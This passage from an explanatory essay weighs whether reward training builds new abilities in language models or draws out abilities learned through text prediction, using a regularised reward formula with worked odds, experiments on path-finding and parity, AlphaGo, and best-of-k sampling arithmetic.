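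The amount of searching matters too. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars when it solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids in September 2026. With so many attempts, a system can succeed even if each one has little chance. Crediting prediction alone with the proof about waves would require a similar proof from a model trained only to predict text, with the same amount of searching and the same methods of checking.

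### Does reward build abilities or draw them out?

Supporters of the prediction view can reply that reward mostly draws out abilities that text prediction has already built. Because a model learns from its successes, it must sometimes solve a problem before reward can teach it to do so reliably.

The mathematics of a common method supports them up to a point. To stop a model from changing too much, developers often maximise its average reward minus β times the gap, in bits, between its new probabilities and its old ones. The best solution is

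new probability ∝ old probability × 2^(reward / β)

If β is 0.1, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, every right answer becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times more likely relative to the wrong ones. A model that was right 1 per cent of the time will now be right 91 per cent of the time. But a model that was right once in a billion attempts will still be right only about once in a million, and an answer that had no chance before will still have none.

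This limit applies to a single round of training. If developers use the improved model as the new starting point and repeat the process twice, the odds grow about a billionfold in total, and an answer that came up once in a billion attempts comes up about half the time. The first success is hard to get because it would take around a billion attempts. Developers can start with easier problems and hope that the methods the model learns there make success on harder ones more common. After enough rounds, drawing out an ability and building one differ only in degree.

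Some experiments suggest that further training draws out abilities a model already has, rather than building new ones. In the star-shaped maps described earlier, Xu and colleagues' models (2026) solved 20-step paths after only 20 rounds of training to write out the steps. That is too little training to teach a model from scratch how to follow a connection, so they must have already learned most of what they needed. In Dong and colleagues' experiment (2025), reward greatly improved the model's predictions when it wrote out its reasoning, but the original model had done almost as well by answering directly, so most of the knowledge was there before the reward.

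The 2025 experiment on parity, the task with strings of 0s and 1s, fits both accounts. The models beat chance only after the researchers began rewarding right answers, so prediction alone had not been enough. But some of the training texts showed the steps for solving the task, so the models may have learned the method from them and used it too rarely to help.

Games provide clearer evidence that reward can build abilities. DeepMind's AlphaGo improved at Go by playing against itself, and Poth and colleagues (2025) suggest that this let it explore positions that no single person would be likely to meet. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still without learning from any human games, so its ability can't have come from predicting people. But Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, and it is much harder to reward a model for good judgement about history or medicine. OpenAI's proof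 of 2026 suggests that mathematics is closer to Go in this respect, because a computer can check an argument. The proof doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from reward.

Researchers could test this by giving the model many attempts before its reward training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of success on each attempt, 1,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The test works best for proofs, since a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. If the original model finds a proof in 1,000 attempts and the trained model finds it in two, training with reward has mainly made an existing ability more reliable. If the original model fails a million times, it is hard to argue that prediction had already built the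 ability.

Even where reward only brings out abilities that a model learned through prediction, somebody has to decide which abilities to bring out. A model trained on the internet gives some probability to valid proofs, invalid proofs and jokes about proofs. These probabilities reflect how common each kind of text is, but they don't determine which the model should produce. The people who choose the reward decide that, and they play the same part as U in Hutter's theory.
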